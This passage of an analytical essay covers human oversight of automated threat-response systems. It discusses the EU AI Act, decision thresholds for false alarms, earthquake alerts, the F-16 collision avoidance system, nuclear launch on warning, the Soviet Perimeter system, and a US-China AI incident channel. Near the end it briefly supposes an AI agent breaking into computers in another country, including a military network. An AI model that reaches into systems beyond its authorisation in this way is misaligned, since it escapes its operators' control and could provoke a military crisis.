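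Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November ended with an agreement to spend up to two more years discussing possible rules for weapons with little or no human oversight. About 100 countries had backed regulating these weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to listing what an overseer needs. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

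The experiments support some parts of this approach more than others. Making people aware of automation bias was the only remedy that reduced errors of commission in Skitka's experiments, and it did not reduce errors of omission. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they shared one screen and divided the work, so two people checking separately might do better.

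Article 14 will cover few of the systems that respond to physical threats. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. An amending law has also postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

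None of these texts specifies how much the person must be able to know. Article 14 requires an overseer to understand the system and its output, but not to have any evidence from outside it. An officer with three independent sources and an officer who sees only a single digit on a screen could both be exercising "appropriate" judgement. Practice inside the Pentagon is also uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, as the department's guidelines recommend. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent the other projects.

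SAC adopted a more exact rule after the alarms of June 1980. Under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

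## Response time, reversibility and the threshold for acting

That comparison took time, so SAC's officers also had to decide how sure they needed to be before starting the engines. That depended on how much harm a needless start would do and how much would be lost by starting late.

### When acting is worth the risk

Let p be the chance that a threat is real, given everything known so far. Acting on a false alarm costs C. If the threat is real, acting averts a loss of B, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. On average, acting is better than doing nothing if

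pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + B)

Braking a train for an earthquake delays the passengers if no earthquake comes and may prevent a derailment if one does. With C at 1 and B at 1,000, braking is worthwhile if the chance of an earthquake is above about 0.1 percent. The following table applies the formula to four responses, with invented costs.

| Response | C | B | Act if the chance is above |
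|---|---|---|---|
| Brake a train for an earthquake | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Stop a factory's production line | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Shoot down an unidentified aircraft | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Launch nuclear missiles on warning | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

Launching missiles doesn't stop warheads that are already on their way, so B in the last row excludes the cities those warheads would destroy. B counts only what launching now gains over launching after the attack, mainly the use of missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. C is the harm from a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. The threshold approaches certainty as C grows relative to B, and if launching early gains nothing, no probability of attack is high enough to justify it.

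A threshold of 99.9 percent requires odds of about 1,000 to 1. If the odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 2,000, two independent confirmations with likelihood ratios of 1,000 each would raise them to 500 to 1, about half the required odds.

A system with a poor world model can still make good decisions if its response does little harm when mistaken. Suppose its reports of 99.9 percent certainty are right only 1 percent of the time. A railway should still brake a train on such a report, because 1 percent is ten times the 0.1 percent threshold for braking. A government that launched missiles on the same evidence would almost certainly start a war by mistake. If only one alarm in 2,000 is true, the chance of a real threat is 0.05 percent, which is below the braking threshold, so the train should keep running.

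### What waiting is worth

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but an operator can often wait for more evidence. Suppose conclusive evidence will arrive in one minute, and acting then would still avert a share r of the loss. Waiting avoids the cost of a false alarm but gives up (1 − r)B if the threat is real. Acting at once is better than waiting only if

p > C / [C + (1 − r)B]

Suppose an alarm has a 5 percent chance of being true, acting on a false alarm causes a loss of 1, and acting on a true one averts a loss of 40. The first formula gives a threshold of 2.4 percent, so acting is better than doing nothing. But if 80 percent of the loss can still be avoided after a minute, the threshold for acting at once rises to 11 percent, and the operator should wait. If the whole loss can still be avoided after a minute, waiting is better at any probability short of certainty. If a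 minute's delay makes acting useless, the second formula becomes the first. The less conclusive the evidence gained by waiting, the less reason the operator has to wait.

A reversible response, such as sending Strategic Air Command's bombers into the air, can avoid the choice between acting early and waiting for more information, because it can be started early and called off if later information shows it isn't needed.

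### Consequences missing from the list

C and B include only the consequences that somebody has listed, and that list can be as incomplete as a list of threats. Suppose the railway counts only delays, but one emergency stop in 100 injures a standing passenger, at a cost of 500. The true C is then 6, and the threshold is 0.6 percent. An alarm with a 0.2 percent chance of being true would justify braking if only delays were counted, but not once injuries are included.

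Cruise's engineers knew that a stopped car could block traffic, but they didn't allow for a person underneath the car. Starting SAC's engines in June 1980 would also have seemed a minor step to someone who counted the fuel and lost sleep but left out a possible Soviet reaction. An omitted consequence matters most when the response is irreversible, because nobody can stop the response once the consequence appears.

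### Trains and telephones

Earthquake warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and send an alert before the strongest shaking arrives. An earthquake's first waves, called P waves, travel at about 6 kilometres per second and usually do little damage. The stronger S waves follow at about 3.5 kilometres per second. A computer uses the P waves recorded at the nearest seismometers to estimate the earthquake's location and size. Radio and telephone networks then carry the alert much faster than either wave travels.

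If the system sends an alert 8 seconds after the earthquake begins, a city 100 kilometres away has about 20 seconds before the S waves arrive. Anyone within 28 kilometres gets no warning. Every extra second spent checking the data gives everyone else one second less warning and extends the radius of the zone without warning by 3.5 kilometres.

On Japan's high-speed lines, seismometers beside the tracks and along the coast can trigger a power cut, which makes trains brake automatically. A train may not stop before the shaking arrives. One that is moving at 300 km/h and slows by 0.8 metres per second every second will still be moving at about 240 km/h after 20 seconds, but it will have lost about a third of its kinetic energy. In the great earthquake of March 2011, no high-speed train carrying passengers derailed. In 2004, one derailed near Nagaoka because the earthquake began so close that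 strong shaking reached the train within seconds, but nobody on board was hurt.

On 5 January 2018, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned people around Tokyo of strong shaking that never came. Two small earthquakes, one off the coast of Ibaraki and one about 300 kilometres away in Toyama, had begun at almost the same time, and the agency's computer treated them as one. An earthquake off Ibaraki would have had to be very large to shake seismometers in Toyama that hard. The seismometers were accurate, but the program wrongly attributed their readings to a single source, much as the computer at Thule had paired old echoes with the latest pulse.

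The agency already knew of this problem. Overlapping aftershocks had caused many wrong warnings in 2011, and in 2016 the agency had introduced a method that separated them better. After the false alert, it revised how its program decides which readings belong together. In March 2018 it also began using a method, planned before the false alert, that predicts the shaking at a place from the shaking already recorded nearby. This method doesn't require working out how many earthquakes there are, so it depends on fewer assumptions, but it gives less warning.

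In Nevada, faulty data played a larger part. Shortly after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake warning system, reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. The alert sounded on phones in eastern California and around Sacramento and San Francisco, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The USGS cancelled it several minutes later according to Fang (2025) in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, or about an hour later according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*.

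USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data processing centres. The fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. A program that treated the five readings as independent would have greatly overestimated the evidence for an earthquake, since a single fault caused three of them. ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

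Later data might have exposed the error. During a real earthquake in the same region on 9 December 2024, ShakeAlert revised its magnitude estimate from 5.7 to 5.8 as data came in, and the error in its location estimate fell from 5.1 to 2.6 kilometres. For the false alert, it recorded an initial, peak and final magnitude of 5.9. Two events can't establish a rule, but shaking from a real earthquake of that size should have reached more stations within seconds, and its absence there would have been evidence that the alert was false.

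The region has little time for such a check. In December 2024 the first message went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. S waves travelling at 3.5 kilometres per second would have reached Carson City, 63 kilometres away, less than two seconds later. USGS said it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers while still requiring extremely rapid alerts.

A false alert can also make later ones less effective, because people who have taken cover for nothing may ignore the next warning. It can have political consequences too. The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) reports that California lawmakers demanded more information about the system. These drawbacks are a reason to reduce false alerts, but they are small compared with the harm that a few seconds' warning can prevent, so a fairly high rate of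 false alerts would still be acceptable.

### A pull-up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from hard turns. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, takes control to prevent this. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

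The designers, who included engineers from NASA and Lockheed Martin, gave the collision-avoidance system three priorities in a fixed order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because a needless pull-up can be dangerous in combat or close formation, and pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

These priorities explain why the system acts so late. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses about 200 metres of height during a pull-up of this strength, and each second of delay adds another 125 metres. Waiting does no harm until the aircraft reaches the minimum height it needs to recover, and the pilot may correct the dive first. Below that height, acting has almost no value. By waiting until the aircraft reaches that height, the system avoids most false alarms without information about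 the pilot's intentions.

A conscious pilot can override the manoeuvre. This leaves the decision with the person who may know something missing from the system's world model, without requiring anything of a pilot who has passed out. In May 2016, a student lost consciousness over Arizona in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep supersonic dive before the system pulled it up. By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Some might have recovered without help, but an unconscious pilot close to the ground very probably would not have. The system still can't avoid another aircraft, or a tower missing from its map.

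### Launch on warning and its minutes

An aircraft's needless pull-up ends within seconds, and a stopped train can start again, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile. The alternative to launch on warning is to ride out the attack and retaliate once it is certain that one has occurred. Some writers use "launch under attack" as a synonym for launch on warning, while others reserve it for a launch that requires stronger confirmation, such as a nuclear explosion or agreement between several sensors.

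According to Borning, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Radars may not detect the missile until about halfway through its flight, so officers who wait for radar confirmation have 15 minutes left to confer, reach the President, explain the situation, receive a decision, send the order and get the missiles out of their silos. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide. The Soviet Union would have had 12 minutes or less after a launch of Pershing II missiles from Western Europe.

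Military planners considered the minutes before impact worth using because missiles had become more accurate. A warhead that lands close enough can destroy a missile in a hardened silo, but it does little harm if the silo is empty. According to the National Security Archive, Minuteman missiles could launch within seconds of a warning. The Archive also says the Soviet Union adopted the same posture, but Podvig disputes this.

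American officials long avoided saying whether the United States would launch on warning. In 1983 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and General John Vessey told senators that the new MX missiles would be vulnerable only if the country rode out an attack, but refused to say whether it was moving away from riding one out. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, testified that the forces were in practice "operationally geared for launch on warning". The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 says that the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on it to retaliate.

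According to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom, a critic inside the government, argued in the fall of 1979 against firing Minuteman missiles rapidly in response to electronic warnings because he thought the warning systems were not good enough. The Pentagon had woken him over a falling rocket that October, and simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's screens in November.

Even with better sensors, a warning system could mistake an accidental launch for a deliberate attack, because satellites and radars would correctly detect the missile but not the cause of its launch. According to Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, considered launch on warning technically viable in 1969 but feared how it would work after a small or accidental Soviet attack. An accidental launch is conceivable. War on the Rocks'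 *Launch Under Attack* describes how, on 10 January 1984, operators received a message that an American Minuteman III was starting its launch sequence by itself, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk.

### Garwin's fifty missiles

Garwin, as Borning quotes him, proposed a way to keep some of the benefit of a fast response while making a mistake easier to survive. The United States would build the capability but enable it only if its missile submarines had become vulnerable. If satellites then detected a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman III missiles would launch unarmed, and an encrypted command could arm their warheads in flight. The rest would be decided in advance, so national leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. Garwin also discussed missiles that would launch armed but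 accept a command to disarm, and missiles that nobody could disarm.

He hoped no mistaken launch would ever occur. If one did, he preferred that the missiles be unarmed and that the United States not use up its whole land-based force.

Borning objects that the plan gives up dual phenomenology, because it relies on several infrared satellites and no radar. Using several satellites protects against a failure in one of them, but sunlight or an unfamiliar rocket might mislead them all. The plan also saves time by reducing the decision to one question, which leaves little room for context such as where a head of government is.

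His other objection is that the Soviet Union would detect 50 missiles coming towards it and might retaliate. American commanders could still withhold the arming command, but Soviet radars could not show that the warheads were unarmed. The launch would therefore be reversible only from the American side. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), Garwin said that after a Soviet first strike, the Soviets would certainly be ready to launch their remaining weapons as soon as the United States fired back. A mistaken launch in peacetime is a different situation, but Garwin's remark makes Borning's fear hard to dismiss.

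Borning argues that a government would almost certainly activate launch on warning only in a crisis, so a system it didn't fully trust would begin operating when caution mattered most.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985, and Russian officers have since said that it still exists.

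*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises how the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly worked. Somebody first had to switch it on. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. According to other accounts, officers there could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

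Soviet officers have disagreed on whether the last step needed a person. Valery Yarynich, who had worked on command systems, said that the military considered and rejected a fully automatic version, and that officers in the bunker made the decision. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that sensors could trigger the launch automatically. Yarynich's account is more detailed and fits with Schwartz and Horowitz, who call the system semiautonomous. But the evidence comes mostly from interviews, and nobody outside Russia can inspect the equipment. Even if an officer did make the launch, the system would differ little from an automatic one if he had to launch whenever a light came on.

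Perimeter could make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who believes that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Perimeter also waited for a nuclear explosion, which is much stronger evidence of an attack than a radar echo or a flash of infrared light.

The Soviet system's reported launch conditions still depend on an incomplete world model. An accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead might set off the seismic, radiation and pressure sensors and also cut the communications link, which would meet all the conditions without an attack. SAC had a much milder version of this problem in 1961, when its lines to Colorado went dead. Borning mentions a possible similar American arrangement, in which forces would launch after losing contact for some time during a crisis, but any such plans are secret.

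### Threats that a machine would carry out

A country might also automate its nuclear forces in order to make threats. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since the other side could retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a country can still pressure an opponent by creating a risk that it doesn't fully control, like a mountaineer who moves towards the edge while roped to a rival. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could create this kind of risk, because a computer won't hold back from a disastrous launch unless somebody has programmed it to.

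The researchers tested this in three experiments, one on British Members of Parliament and two on samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help Estonia. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or one that an automated system would carry out. They measured how likely participants thought nuclear use would be if NATO ignored the warning, and how willing they were to give in.

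Both kinds of explicit threat were more believable and effective than the ambiguous one. All three experiments gave some evidence that automation strengthened the threat further, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the politicians did not. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated threat also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

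The study is good evidence of how people react to a hypothetical threat, and its sample of politicians makes it more relevant than most surveys. But its participants were told that the system existed. In a real crisis, the threatened government would have to decide whether the system was real, whether it was switched on and whether anyone could switch it off. Perimeter can't have frightened anyone in this way during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Schwartz and Horowitz say their results do not mean states should adopt such systems, but they warn that some may have an incentive to.

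### The case for speed

The action threshold applies once an alarm has sounded, but the main argument for a fast response is that it makes attacks less likely. An enemy may be more willing to attack if it expects to destroy most of a country's missiles and its leadership before that country can respond. Readiness to launch on warning removes that prospect. General Richard Ellis of Strategic Air Command told Congress that the option was useful because an enemy could not be certain the United States wouldn't use it. A directive signed by Reagan also treated launch on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain", according to the National Security Archive.

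Suppose a country that always rides out attacks would face one every 1,000 years on average, and that readiness to launch on warning would halve that rate. The policy would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the policy does more harm than good unless mistaken launches are rarer than that. With two false alarms a year, leaders would have to mistake fewer than one in 4,000 for an attack. The 147 detections that American officers resolved correctly in 1979 and 1980 are far too few to establish such a low error rate.

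The benefit also depends on how vulnerable the forces are. American submarines at sea could survive an attack on the silos, so launching on warning would add less to American deterrence than to Soviet deterrence, because the Soviet Union kept more of its warheads on land. If submarines became easy to find, Garwin's condition would be met and the case for speed would be stronger. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States develop its own automated system because they believed attacks were becoming too fast for humans to decide how to respond.

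Ellis's argument works even if the government never intends to launch on warning, because the enemy only has to think that it might. The government could therefore bluff, but the equipment and drills that make the bluff believable also make a hasty launch possible. An enemy who believes the bluff may also prepare to launch quickly, which makes each side's mistakes more dangerous to the other.

### Buying time

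A government can reduce this danger by arranging its forces so that a doubtful alarm doesn't require an immediate decision. With graded responses, officers take minor, reversible steps first and leave the irreversible one until the evidence is much stronger. Strategic Air Command's crews could start their engines at a low probability of attack, take off at a higher one, and still turn back. Each step needs its own threshold, which must account for how an opponent might react to seeing that step.

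Forces that can survive an attack reduce B, the benefit of launching at once, and so raise the threshold. In the 1980s Blair proposed a policy of "no immediate second use", under which nobody could order a nuclear response for 24 hours after a Soviet attack. Borning thought this would make a crisis much more stable. Submarines could wait that long, but he questioned whether the command and communications systems would still work. If they would not, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by destroying those systems.

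Lowering alert levels, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles, makes a rapid launch physically impossible. If the missiles took a day to prepare, a false alarm lasting 33 minutes could not lead to a launch. Critics reply that in a crisis both sides might race to restore their readiness, and the first to finish might be tempted to strike. The risk is real, but slow preparation could still prevent a mistaken launch in quiet times, when most false alarms have occurred. Verification is difficult, because a country that secretly kept its missiles ready would have an advantage.

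Launch notices tell radar operators about a planned launch before it can cause an alarm, but only if the notices reach them. Norway's notice in 1995 did not. A hotline can provide missing information after an alarm. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Borning pointed out that its terminals were in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, neither of which could withstand a nuclear attack.

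A reassuring message over a hotline is weak evidence by itself. An attacker would deny an attack as readily as an innocent government, so a bare denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A message is stronger evidence if the recipient can check it, for instance by comparing a stated point of impact with the missile's track.

### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for incidents involving AI. American officials announced the plan before the two presidents met in Washington (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and the White House confirmed it on 25 September (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The Chinese government's statement had almost the same wording, but used "AI" where the American statement used "SI", for super intelligence (*U.S.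 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Neither statement defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

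The channel could provide context that sensors do not record. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese officers might reasonably take the intrusion for the start of an attack. A message with technical details they could check would give them another explanation. It would have to arrive before they responded, so the company would need to tell the American government about the incident within minutes or hours.

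The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

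Previous agreements of this kind have failed before they could be useful. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share missile warning data, but it never opened.
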